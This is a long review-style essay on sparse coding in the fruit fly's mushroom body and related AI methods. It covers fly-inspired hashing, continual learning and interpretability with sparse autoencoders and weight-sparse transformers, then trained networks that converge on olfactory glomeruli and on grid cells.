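If two unrelated odours each activate 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, each cell that responds to the first has a 5% chance of also responding to the second. The two odours therefore share 5 cells on average, and nearly all pairs share between 1 and 9. If every odour activated half the cells, two unrelated odours would share, on average, 500 of the 1,000 cells that each activates.

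Overlap matters because learning changes the synapses of whichever cells are active. Suppose a fly receives a shock with odour A, and the synapses from A's 100 cells onto an output neuron for approach drop to zero. An unrelated odour B then loses 5 of its 100 inputs to that neuron. If each odour activated half of all cells, B would lose 50% of its inputs. Sparse activity slows the build-up of interference but does not prevent it. After ten unrelated odours are paired with shocks, an eleventh would lose about 40% of its inputs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

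Real odours often resemble one another, and similar odours share more Kenyon cells, as the review *Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence* notes. Theory gives an idea of how many more. Let *s* measure the similarity of two inputs, from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. For random weights drawn from a bell curve, which engineers often use, Shen and colleagues put the shared fraction of the active cells at roughly

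(l/m)^(1−s)

where *m* is the total number of cells and *l* the number active. With 5% active, inputs with a similarity of 0.5 share about 22% of their active cells, and inputs with a similarity of 0.9 share about 74%. The recoding therefore keeps similar odours more alike than unrelated ones, but pushes all of them further apart. The fly's sparse wiring of ones and zeros also reduces similarity strongly.

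An experiment on living flies supports this account. Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, blocked the feedback inhibition from APL. More Kenyon cells responded to each odour, and the codes for different odours became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones.

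### The cost in noise

A weakness of random expansion is that it also makes two sniffs of the same odour, which are never quite identical, less similar. By the same formula, two sniffs with a similarity of 0.9 share 74% of their active cells when 5% of cells are active, but only 63% when 1% are active.

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analysed this problem for clustered inputs, where each cluster contains the noisy versions of one stimulus. They found that expansion through random weights amplifies the noise, and does so more as the code becomes sparser. In his lecture, Sompolinsky measured noise on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for patterns no more alike than those of unrelated stimuli. In his example, a single random expansion raised the noise from 0.2 to 0.6.

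A readout of randomly expanded inputs therefore works best at an intermediate level of activity, as MothNet did when 5% to 20% of its Kenyon cells were active. Adding cells reduces the readout's error, but with noisy inputs the error levels off above zero, however large the layer becomes.

This seems to contradict *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), which cites earlier studies as showing that sparse representations resist noise better than dense ones. The two claims probably concern different kinds of noise. If a few units of a finished sparse code change, a detector trained on that code can still recognize it. Babadi and Sompolinsky studied noise that enters before the expansion, where it can change which units become active.

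Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar limit one stage earlier, in the inhibition between channels of the antennal lobe. This inhibition raised their model's accuracy on 1,000 odours from 75% to 92% at a moderate noise level, but lowered it from 59% to 54% at the highest level tested. The tendency of neurons to fire less under sustained stimulation helped at every noise level.

To fix this, Babadi and Sompolinsky made the input weights reflect the clusters. In the version Sompolinsky described, each cluster is first assigned a random set of active cells. A Hebbian rule then strengthens the connections from the cluster's central input pattern to those cells. Noisy versions of a stimulus then tend to activate the same cells, and a sparser code suppresses noise instead of amplifying it. Unlike random wiring, which works on the first odour an animal encounters, this method requires the animal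 to learn how its inputs cluster.

### How many inputs a cell should have

A Kenyon cell with one input would only copy a channel, so 50 channels would allow only 50 different cells. With six inputs per cell, almost 16 million combinations are possible. But more inputs also make the cells more alike. Two cells that each sample *K* of the 50 channels at random have an average of K²/50 channels in common, which is 0.72 when *K* is 6 and 8 when *K* is 20.

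Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, looked for the best compromise. They measured the dimension of a layer, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activity varies:

dim = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2. If their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the dimension is only about 1.1, because nearly all the activity varies along one direction. For the fly's Kenyon cells and for the granule cells of the cerebellum, the dimension was highest when each cell had only a few inputs, close to the numbers that anatomists have counted. Dense wiring became better when supervised learning could also adjust the input synapses.

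Development seems to keep the number of inputs per Kenyon cell stable. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports experiments that raised the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells. The projection neurons then grew only 25% to 50% of their usual number of output sites, and each Kenyon cell kept its usual number of inputs. This fits the theory, although a fixed growth programme in the Kenyon cells could have the same effect without any benefit to coding. The usual number is also only an average, and Rohlfs found in fly wiring data that neurons in the same layer differ widely in how connected they are.

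The locust has a very different design. It has about 50,000 Kenyon cells, 25 times as many as one hemisphere of the fly, and each samples about half of the 800 projection neurons. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* explains this sampling by the number of possible combinations of projection neurons, which is greatest when a cell samples exactly half. The fly's wiring looks poor by that standard, so *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* used simulations to look for conditions that favour each design.

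The agreement between theory and the fly therefore depends on what the theorist chooses to maximize and what inputs the theorist assumes. Xie and colleagues (2023) point out that theories of dimension typically consider the sorting of random, high-dimensional inputs into categories. The rate model that Schlegel and colleagues used to predict the number of inputs per Kenyon cell likewise treats odour channels as uncorrelated, although real ones are correlated. Artificial networks that converge to about six inputs per cell during training provide somewhat independent support.

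### Search, continual learning and words

*A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) turned the fly's recoding into a method of similarity search. An image search engine, for example, has to find the stored images most like a new one without comparing it with every image in full. Engineers often use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short code, or hash, so that similar items tend to get similar codes. The usual version multiplies the input by a few dense sets of random weights. The fly's version subtracts the average level of the input, then expands the result into a larger set of units, each of which adds up a small random sample of the input values. The units with the highest totals form the hash.

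For a given hash length, the fly's version found an item's true nearest neighbours more accurately than the usual method on image descriptors, word vectors and handwritten digits. Its advantage was largest for short hashes. The expansion also takes little computation, because each unit performs only a few additions.

Shen and colleagues used the same code to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. Their FlyModel has about 40 Kenyon cells for each input and one output neuron for each class. When it learns an input of class *j*, the weight from Kenyon cell *i* to that class's output neuron grows by βφᵢ, where β is the learning rate. All other weights, including those for previously learned classes, stay the same, so learning a new class can interfere with the model's memory of an old one only where their codes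 overlap.

The main test combined ten handwritten digits with ten kinds of clothing. The models learned these classes in ten tasks of two classes each, and saw each training image once. The comparison methods were an ordinary network and three methods that protect old memories. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to important weights, gradient episodic memory stores old examples, and brain-inspired replay generates imitations of old activity. Memory loss is a task's accuracy just after training minus its accuracy at the end of the experiment.

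| Method | Accuracy after 10 classes | Average memory loss |
|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | 86% | 0.07 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 77% | 0.42 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 69% | 0.24 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58% | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network | 19% | nearly 1, except for the latest task |

After training on all 20 classes, the FlyModel still scored 11 percentage points below a network trained on all the classes in random order. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs of 100 kinds of object, it scored 13 points below such a network and at least 15 points above the other continual-learning methods.

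Shen and colleagues also replaced parts of the design. Without the winner-take-all step, average accuracy on the 20 classes fell to 7%. With the sparse code but an ordinary trained readout, in which every weight could change, accuracy was 54%. The full model reached 75% in the same comparison. The sparse code therefore mattered more, but restricting which weights could change also helped.

The theory behind the FlyModel shows how sparse the code needs to be. Under this learning rule, each output neuron's weights approach a multiple of the average code of its class. Suppose each class has up to *N* typical inputs, or prototypes, and any two prototypes in the data share at most a fraction *f* of their active cells. The model can learn to classify all the prototypes correctly if *f* is smaller than 1/*N*. With ten prototypes per class, *f* must stay below 0.1. By the formula given earlier, a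 code with 5% of its cells active meets this condition only if no two prototypes have a similarity above about 0.23. With 1% active, the limit rises to 0.5.

Separate networks, already trained on Japanese characters or a large photograph collection, turned each image into a list of features. The FlyModel and the other methods all received these features, so the comparison is fair, but the results concern only how a system stores associations, not how it finds useful features. Shen and colleagues also set the active share to one divided by the number of classes, or 5% for 20 classes and 1% for 100. When new classes keep arriving, the number of classes isn't known in advance.

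The model also strengthens synapses where the fly weakens them. Shen and colleagues argue that the net effect is the same for two classes, but that with more than two, weakening the synapses onto every wrong class would increase interference. The model's success with 20 classes is therefore partly due to this difference from the fly.

Algorithms of this kind can also work with learned input wiring instead of random wiring. In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained the connections into the Kenyon cells of a similar network. A word embedding is a code for a word, designed so that words with related meanings have similar codes. The network received words along with their surrounding text, and a local learning rule adjusted the input weights without labels. A word's code was the set of Kenyon cells it activated most strongly. These codes performed comparably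 to standard embeddings and needed much less computing. After training, some Kenyon cells received their strongest inputs from words on a common theme, which random wiring would not produce.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

In these studies, "sparse" can mean that few units are active or that few connections exist. Interpretability researchers also use the term "sparse dictionary" for a large set of learned features, only a few of which are needed to describe any one input. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

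*Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* separated the effects of sparse connectivity and sparse activity in a model of the cerebellum. Networks with few connections per cell learned faster than densely connected networks, although the share of active cells was on average about the same in both, so the benefit must have come from something other than sparse activity.

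| | Share of units active | Connections into a unit | What sets those connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's Kenyon cells | about 5% | about 6 of 50 channels | near-random growth |
| FlyModel | 1% to 5% | about 12% of inputs | random draw |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small share, which the designer controls | usually all inputs | training to reconstruct activity |
| Weight-sparse transformer | about 25% | very few; about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in the sparsest models | training to predict text |

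A sparse autoencoder analyses a network that has already been trained. It takes the activity *x* of one layer and, in a common version, computes

z = the *k* largest entries of Wx + b, with the rest set to 0

x̂ = Dz

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *D* and the offsets *b* until the reconstruction x̂ is close to *x*. The columns of *D* form the dictionary, and researchers try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The first line has almost the same form as the fly's recoding, with *W* in place of the random table Θ. The second line has no counterpart in the fly's circuit, where the Kenyon cells don't have to reconstruct the odour and no training selects the combinations they detect.

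Researchers use autoencoders because they suspect that language models have a property called superposition. According to this hypothesis, a dense network squeezes the computations of a much larger, sparser network into too few units, so each unit takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid superposition during training instead of untangling it afterwards. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero.

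They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could perform each task. They ablated all units outside that part by fixing each one's activity at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. When the researchers ablated only the units in these circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

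One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a string. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, where the average becomes diluted, and it did.

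The researchers explained three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. Gao and colleagues consider weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach to single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

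### Whether a Kenyon cell stands for a nameable feature

A Kenyon cell's mechanism is easy to describe because the cell receives input from only about half a dozen glomeruli. An anatomist can identify them, and a physiologist can then estimate which odours will excite the cell. But those odours are unlikely to form a category that a person would recognize, such as "ripe fruit" or "alcohol", because near-random wiring joins channels whether or not their odorants have anything in common.

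The theory explains why the fly does not need such meanings. The proofs by Shen and colleagues depend on how much the codes for different inputs overlap. If the wiring into all 2,000 cells were redrawn at random, every cell would respond to a new set of odours, but the overlaps between odours would stay about the same. An output neuron that learned from the new codes would therefore do about as well as before. Separability depends on the codes of the whole population, not on whether each cell has a meaning that can be named. Flies can also learn from an arbitrary set of artificially activated Kenyon cells, so the output neuron does not need those meanings either.

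Learning the input weights doesn't guarantee that each cell represents something we can name, either. In Sompolinsky's scheme for suppressing noise, each cluster of stimuli gets a random set of cells, so a given cell would respond reliably to several unrelated clusters.

People are more likely to be able to name what a cell represents if training makes related inputs activate the same cells. In the network by Liang and colleagues, training makes words that occur in similar contexts activate the same units. Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that spreading one concept over many units would use up too many of them. Both systems also take words or pieces of code as input, which people can already read, whereas a glomerulus responds to a range of odorants that may have no common name. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that only some of the units in their circuits kept a single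 meaning across all the training data.

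## Trained networks that arrive at a biological design

MothNet and the FlyModel have a large layer of rarely active units because their designers copied it from insects. In convergence, a network develops such a feature through training, without anyone building it in.

A network that develops an animal's design through training could be stronger evidence about the animal than a network built to copy that design. A copied feature is present whether or not the task requires it, but a trained network could have turned out differently. If it develops the animal's design, something in the task or in the network's constraints probably favours that design.

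Biologists reason similarly about evolution. The ancestors of flies and mice separated about 500 million years ago. Flies and mice have odour receptors from different gene families, and their smell circuits develop by different steps, yet both normally have one receptor type per receptor neuron and one per glomerulus. In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked whether an artificial network, which has no genes or embryonic development, would also arrive at this design.

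The argument fails if the designers built in the feature without noticing, or if they tried many networks and kept those that showed it. It holds up fairly well for the smell circuit but is harder to defend for grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their position.

### An odour task with no wiring to copy

In the task that Wang and colleagues devised, an odour is a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor type. They drew 200 odours at random as prototypes and assigned two to each of 100 classes. Every other odour belongs to the class of its nearest prototype, where the distance between odours *x* and *y* is

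√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅₀ − y₅₀)²]

For example, with only two receptor types, the odour (0.6, 0.3) lies 0.14 from a prototype at (0.7, 0.2) and 0.45 from one at (0.2, 0.5), so it belongs to the first prototype's class. The two prototypes of a class can be far apart, much as several unrelated smells can all signal food. With one prototype per class, a network could solve the task without the fly's intermediate layers.

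The network had 50 inputs for the receptor types, 500 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons, 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs, one for each class. The fly has about 150 projection neurons, but those that serve the same glomerulus have nearly identical activity, so the researchers combined them. At the start, every unit had random connections to every unit in the next layer, so each receptor neuron had all 50 receptor types and each Kenyon cell received input from all 50 projection neurons.

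Wang and colleagues trained the network in the usual way, by reducing its error on a million odours, each shown 100 times. They allowed no negative weights before the output layer, because the weights there represent either amounts of receptor or excitatory synapses. They also pruned the network as it trained, permanently setting a weight to zero once it fell below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of inputs to the layer. For Kenyon cells this threshold was 0.02, and the starting weights lay between 0.02 and 0.08.

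The trained network classified about 75% of new odours correctly, compared with 1% by chance. Three features of its wiring resembled the fly's.

**Glomeruli.** Nearly all of each receptor neuron's input came to depend on a single receptor type. Each projection neuron kept strong connections from about ten receptor neurons, all with the same type. Wang and colleagues measured this with a score for each projection neuron,

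(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where *w₁* and *w₂* are its strongest and second-strongest average connections from any two receptor types. A neuron with weights of 0.40 and 0.02 scores 0.90, while one that draws equally on two types scores 0. The network's average score began near 0 and quickly rose close to 1.

**Few inputs per Kenyon cell.** After training, each Kenyon cell kept strong connections from an average of three to seven projection neurons, depending on the training settings, compared with about six in the fly's connectome. The inputs also looked random, as they do in the fly. Kenyon cells' inputs were about as similar to each other as they were when the researchers shuffled the connections.

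**Separate innate and learned pathways.** In another experiment, the network also had to label each odour as innately attractive, aversive or neutral, using a second set of outputs. Five receptor types signalled attractive odours and five signalled aversive ones, and each responded about three times as strongly as the other receptors when its odour was present. After training, the network's third layer had split into two groups. About 2,000 cells received five to seven inputs each and connected mainly to the class outputs, like Kenyon cells. Another 50 to 200 typically received one strong input and connected mainly to the outputs for innate labels, like neurons of the lateral horn. When Wang and colleagues ablated the first group, the network lost most of its ability to classify odours but could still identify which were attractive. Ablating the second group had the opposite effect.

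### Why these designs might be good ones

Wang and colleagues explain the glomeruli by their effect on the Kenyon cells. Activity in this expanded layer varies in the most independent ways when the projection neurons that feed it are uncorrelated. The receptor types in the task were already uncorrelated, so the network only had to avoid mixing them in a way that introduced correlations.

The sign of the weights matters. If receptors A and B vary independently and by the same amount, one projection neuron could carry A + B and another A − B without the two being correlated, because the shared variation in A cancels the shared variation in B. But A − B needs a negative weight. If all weights are positive, any two projection neurons that share a receptor are positively correlated. With 50 receptor types and 50 projection neurons, the only way to avoid all sharing is to give each neuron its own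 type.

This explanation differs from the common idea that glomeruli exist to average out noise. The network formed glomeruli even though its inputs had no noise by default.

The small number of inputs to each Kenyon cell is harder to explain. An earlier version of the study, *Evolving the Olfactory System* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), used one prototype per class and found an average of seven inputs per cell. Accuracy could not explain that number, because networks with 1 to 30 inputs per cell did about equally well on that task. The researchers could even build a network by hand that had one input per cell and made no errors.

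Yang and colleagues suggested that training favours networks that tolerate small changes in their weights. They disturbed the weights into the Kenyon cells and measured the angle between the layer's activity before and after. With 50 receptor types, the angle was smallest at about seven inputs per cell. An animal might benefit from the same tolerance, since synapses are unreliable and individuals differ. In 2021, however, Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no theoretical principle that explained the number of inputs in networks trained on fixed classes.

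They tested the number further by changing the size of the network. The mouse has about 1,000 receptor types, and experiments suggest that each neuron in the layer corresponding to the Kenyon cells receives 40 to 100 inputs. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 200 receptor types and fitted a curve for the number of inputs *K*:

K ≈ 0.37 N^0.82

Here *N* is the number of receptor types. For the mouse, the curve gives about 106 inputs, close to the measured range. The researchers also trained networks to keep learning new classes from 16 examples of each, through a local rule at the output synapses. These networks had about five inputs per Kenyon cell at the fly's size, but their curve was much flatter:

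K ≈ 2.84 N^0.12

It gives only seven inputs for the mouse. The second task is closer to what animals do, since they keep learning new odours, yet the first gives the better prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that they tried only one way of adding continued learning. Both predictions also extrapolate to a network five times as large as the largest tested, and the mouse figures are rough estimates from incomplete tracing and indirect stimulation.

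Wang and colleagues offer no comparable theory for the separate innate pathway, but in a control experiment they found that the pathway did not emerge when no receptors responded especially strongly to the innately attractive or aversive odours. This makes sense, because a cell can get an odour's innate meaning from the single channel of a dedicated receptor, whereas the classes depend on combinations of channels. The experiment shows how a network uses specialized receptors, but it does not explain why an animal should have them.

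### What the designers supplied

The wiring began at random, but Wang and colleagues chose the order and size of the layers, the signs of the weights, the odour statistics and the task. They then varied many of these choices.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Negative weights allowed onto projection neurons | Glomeruli largely disappear; accuracy stays the same |
| Fewer Kenyon cells | Projection neurons mix receptor types; accuracy falls |
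| Fewer than 50 projection neurons | Projection neurons mix receptor types; accuracy falls |
| More than 50 projection neurons | Some carry one type and others a mixture; accuracy does not improve |
| Correlated receptor activity | Glomeruli and sparse inputs remain |
| Noise in the input | Glomeruli and sparse inputs remain |
| Feedback inhibition among Kenyon cells | Glomeruli remain; inputs per cell rise from about 7 to about 10 |
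| No pruning | Kenyon cells still have few strong inputs |

The first result is the most revealing because accuracy did not suffer when the glomeruli disappeared, so the task alone does not require them. The task favours glomeruli only in a network with positive weights. That condition is reasonable for the fly, whose receptor neurons excite the projection neurons, so the result is informative about the fly. But it gives no reason to expect glomeruli in an ordinary artificial network, where weights can be positive or negative.

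When the network had more than 50 projection neurons, those that mixed input from different receptor types connected only weakly to the Kenyon cells, and silencing them did little harm to performance. The network therefore still relied mainly on the projection neurons that each took input from a single receptor type.

To find out whether the layer sizes mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,500 units, in which any unit could send signals to any other. The network processed each odour in three steps. Odours entered through 500 units. At the second step, all 2,500 units were available, but only about 50 became strongly active, each taking input from a single receptor type, as projection neurons do. At the third step, nearly all the units were active, with roughly five to ten strong inputs each. Given a fourth step, the network mostly copied the activity of the 50 projection-like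 units to another group before expanding it. The network therefore developed a narrow layer followed by a wide one without having their sizes fixed in advance, although accuracy fell to 67%. The researchers still supplied 50 receptor types, 500 input units and positive weights, and chose by hand the threshold for counting a unit as active.

The evidence for the number of inputs per Kenyon cell is weaker than the evidence for glomeruli. Wang and colleagues counted inputs only in networks with a clear gap between weak and strong connections, so their count of about six does not describe all the networks they trained. They analysed the innate pathway only in networks whose third layer divided best into two groups, but three groups fitted better in some of the 24 they trained. They also fixed one receptor type per receptor neuron after the first experiment, so most of the variations did not test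 that feature.

### The same design from information alone

Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2026) later arrived at much the same early smell circuit without using a classification task. *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* starts from the efficient-coding hypothesis, according to which natural selection shapes the early stages of a sense to preserve as much information about the environment as their physical limits allow.

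The amount of information that a response *r* carries about an odour *c* is

I(r, c) = H(r) − H(r | c)

*H(r)* measures how varied the responses are overall, and *H(r | c)* measures how much they vary when the odour stays the same. A circuit with four equally common responses and no noise conveys 2 bits. If each odour produces one of two responses at random, the circuit conveys only 1 bit. The information conveyed is very hard to calculate for a large nonlinear circuit, so the researchers trained the model to increase a related quantity that they could estimate more reliably.

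Their model covers the first three stages, from receptors to glomeruli. The activity of the receptor neurons is

r = φ(EWc) + noise, with φ(x) = xⁿ / (xⁿ + 1)

The list *c* gives the concentrations of the odorants present, *W* gives the sensitivity of each receptor type to each odorant, and *E* gives the share of each receptor type in each neuron. All sensitivities and shares are positive, and a neuron's shares must add up to 1 because it can make only a limited number of receptors. The researchers optimized *W* first, then *E*, and then the connections from receptor neurons to glomeruli.

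In a network trained with the 21 receptor types of a fly larva, most receptors came to respond to many odorants, and their sensitivities covered about six orders of magnitude, as they do in the animal. Each neuron began with a random mixture of receptor types and ended up with one.

At the size of the adult fly, with 60 receptor types and 1,260 neurons, the result depended on the starting point. Neurons that began with several receptor types kept a handful, while neurons that began with one type kept one. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues found that this happened because optimization had made many receptors sensitive to the same few odorants, which were much more common than the rest. When two receptors respond alike, it matters little whether a neuron carries one or both. After the researchers shuffled the sensitivities, which made the receptors less alike, neurons moved close to one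 type each even from a mixed start. Four other plausible sets of sensitivities gave a similar result. In a separate run with shuffled sensitivities, the researchers optimized the connections to glomeruli, and neurons with the same receptor type converged on the same glomerulus.

The shuffled receptors may be more realistic, because a real receptor probably cannot change its sensitivity to one odorant without changing its sensitivity to others. But the choice between shuffled and optimized receptors affects the conclusion. Venkatesh Murthy, a senior author, told John (2026), in *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species*, that from a random start "you robustly converge on the way animals do it." His statement fits the larva and the adult model with shuffled receptors better than the adult model with optimized receptors.

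The researchers first optimized the receptors on the assumption that each neuron had one receptor type, which could also have favoured the result. They got similar results when they optimized receptors and expression together.

In both studies, a neuron should carry one receptor type because positive weights make mixed channels correlated, which wastes capacity. In the efficient-coding model, glomeruli average out noise across neurons with the same receptor, whereas in the classification network they formed without noise. Averaging out noise and avoiding correlation are compatible, and the animal may benefit from both.

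The two studies also differ on the role of the Kenyon cells. Yang and colleagues found that projection neurons mixed receptor types when few Kenyon cells followed them, and concluded that glomeruli are best only if a later layer expands the code. The efficient-coding model has no such layer, so it provides no evidence for or against the finding of six inputs per Kenyon cell. Its premise is that information is worth preserving, but in the classification network this was true only when a later layer was large enough to use the information.

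The yellow-fever mosquito *Aedes aegypti* is an exception, because many of its receptor neurons carry several receptor types. *When non-canonical olfaction is optimal*, another efficient-coding study, attributes such differences to the odour environment, with each arrangement best in a different kind. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues found that the environment had little effect but that the similarity of the receptors mattered a lot. In their model, carrying several similar receptors does little harm but brings no clear advantage. Jacob Zavatone-Veth, one of the researchers, said in Harvard MCB's *Why Evolution Keeps Returning to the Same Solution for Smell* that minor mixing "doesn't produce a huge benefit." Many of the receptors that occur together in mosquitoes are closely related, so the mixture may be just a by-product of shared gene regulation.

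### Grid cells and path integration

Anatomists have mapped the wiring of the smell circuit, which is an advantage when comparing it with trained networks. For grid cells, researchers have mostly compared networks with the activity of the animal's neurons. A grid cell is a neuron in the mammalian medial entorhinal cortex that fires whenever the animal is at one of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of attempts to explain this pattern.

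Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another so that together they cover the whole space. A rodent has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. Some neurons in a neighbouring layer fire in the same lattice as a grid cell, but only when the animal faces a particular direction.

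Grid cells probably support path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up movements. For example, someone who walks ten steps north and then ten steps east in the dark can use path integration to work out the way back. When experimenters removed a type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells in mice, they disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

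A one-dimensional example shows why a repeating code suits this task. Suppose one module repeats every 30 cm and another every 50 cm. At 70 cm along a corridor, the first module is 10 cm into its cycle and the second is 20 cm into its own. If the animal moves forward 10 cm, each module advances by 10 cm, independently of the other. This update is simple because the spacing is the same throughout a module. Neither module can identify the animal's position alone, but because their spacings differ, together they distinguish every position up to 150 cm.

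A place cell, found in the nearby hippocampus, typically fires in just one area of a room. A code made only of place cells would also be easy to update, but it would need a separate cell for every position.

### Networks that developed grids

In 2018, two groups reported that trained networks had developed units resembling grid cells. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks on path integration. The networks received a sequence of movements and output the resulting position as two coordinates. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some units developed grids, but many were square rather than hexagonal, and other units fired in parallel bands.

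In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a larger system that learned from rewards to navigate. One of its layers developed units with partly grid-like activity. Dorrell and Whittington mention a later objection that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothing a random pattern removes its fine detail and tends to leave patches with a typical spacing, so some of them can look like parts of a lattice.

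Sorscher and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation*, obtained a better match. They trained a recurrent network to predict the activity of simulated place cells instead of two coordinates. The network developed one module of hexagonal grids with a common orientation.

The choice of simulated place cells mattered a great deal. Recordings suggest that a real place cell's activity is highest at the centre of its area and falls off smoothly, roughly like a bell curve (a Gaussian). The simulated cells that the network was trained to match instead followed a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, which has a central peak with a ring of lower activity around it.

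Subtracting the second curve builds in a preferred spacing. Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves, and the frequency *k* of a wave is high when its peaks are close together. If the narrow curve has width *σ₁* and the wide one *σ₂*, and both have the same total, the strength of each frequency in the difference is

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

When two Gaussians have widths of 1 and 2, the strengths of their difference at frequencies of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 are 0, 0.28, 0.47 and 0.14, with a peak near a frequency of 1. The strengths of the narrow Gaussian alone only decline, from 1 to 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14. A network that has to reproduce differences of Gaussians therefore gains most by representing waves near the peak, which all have about the same spacing. If its units cannot have negative activity, these waves combine best into hexagons.

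### The dispute over the readout

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that networks trained on path integration produced grids only with carefully chosen settings and an unrealistic readout. The same approach did not produce grids when the place cells were more realistic. If they are right, a researcher who did not already know about grid cells would have been unlikely to predict them from the task.

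Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their theory predicts grids under certain conditions, including a readout that favours one range of spacings, so a network without such a readout can fail to form grids without contradicting the theory. The debate continued after this reply.

Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to settings is a fatal problem, since the brain could use the settings that work. They are more concerned about the readout, because difference-of-Gaussians curves fit real place cells less well than ordinary bell curves do. That emphasis seems right, because the theory explains the networks, but explaining the animal also requires evidence that its place cells, or some other signal, favour one spacing.

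The dispute affects some parts of the match more than others. Several studies looked for the best representation of position with a similar preference for one spacing but no path integration, and they also found hexagonal grids. In these models, however, the lattices fell into two groups of orientations 30 degrees apart, which experimenters have not seen in animals. When other researchers added path integration, the lattices lined up. Path integration therefore contributes little to the hexagons, but it does seem to produce the common orientation within a module. This shared orientation is the more persuasive case of convergence, although a picture of a single hexagonal unit does not show it.

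### Grids after the dispute

In 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained a network that developed several modules of aligned grids without being trained to predict simulated place cells. They had been among the sceptics, which makes their result somewhat more convincing. But they replaced the place-cell readout with other requirements. Activity had to be positive and keep a constant overall size, different positions had to have clearly different codes, and the code had to use little of the network's capacity. For nearby positions, distance in the code also had to be proportional to distance in space.

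This last requirement also depends on a distance, because the designers have to decide how close positions must be to count as nearby. Dorrell and Whittington show that a closely related requirement in another model favours one band of frequencies, as a difference of Gaussians does. Replacing the place cells therefore removed an unrealistic assumption but left some of the built-in preference for a particular spacing.

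Dorrell and Whittington conclude that most successful models combine path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as positive and economical activity. A network forms several modules only if the measure of accuracy also stops rewarding it for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. They know of only two models whose best solution has several modules, and one is their own, so they are not neutral on this question.

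A further difficulty is that a network can match the animal's grid cells while computing position in another way. In the leading model of the animal, direction-sensitive grid cells pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are slightly shifted, which moves the pattern as the animal moves. Connections between the animal's neurons, estimated from spike timing, fit this model, and the fly's compass uses a similar mechanism in one dimension. Standard recurrent networks seem to work differently. Band-like units do the path integration, and the network can track its position without its grid units. It appears to split two-dimensional movement into separate one-dimensional problems and then assemble the grids from the results.

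*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a recurrent network with a different readout. The network predicts what the animal will sense next from distorted earlier sensations and signals about its movement. Every unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons are. Grid cells and place cells both developed in this one network, and the place cells came first, as they do in young animals. The model also reproduced how both cell types change when experimenters remove a wall or connect two rooms. Because the network had to predict sensations, nobody had to choose a shape for the place cells, which makes the result more promising than one that depends on a difference of Gaussians. However, linking two networks that form grid cells and place cells separately did not work, which suggests that details of the design still matter.

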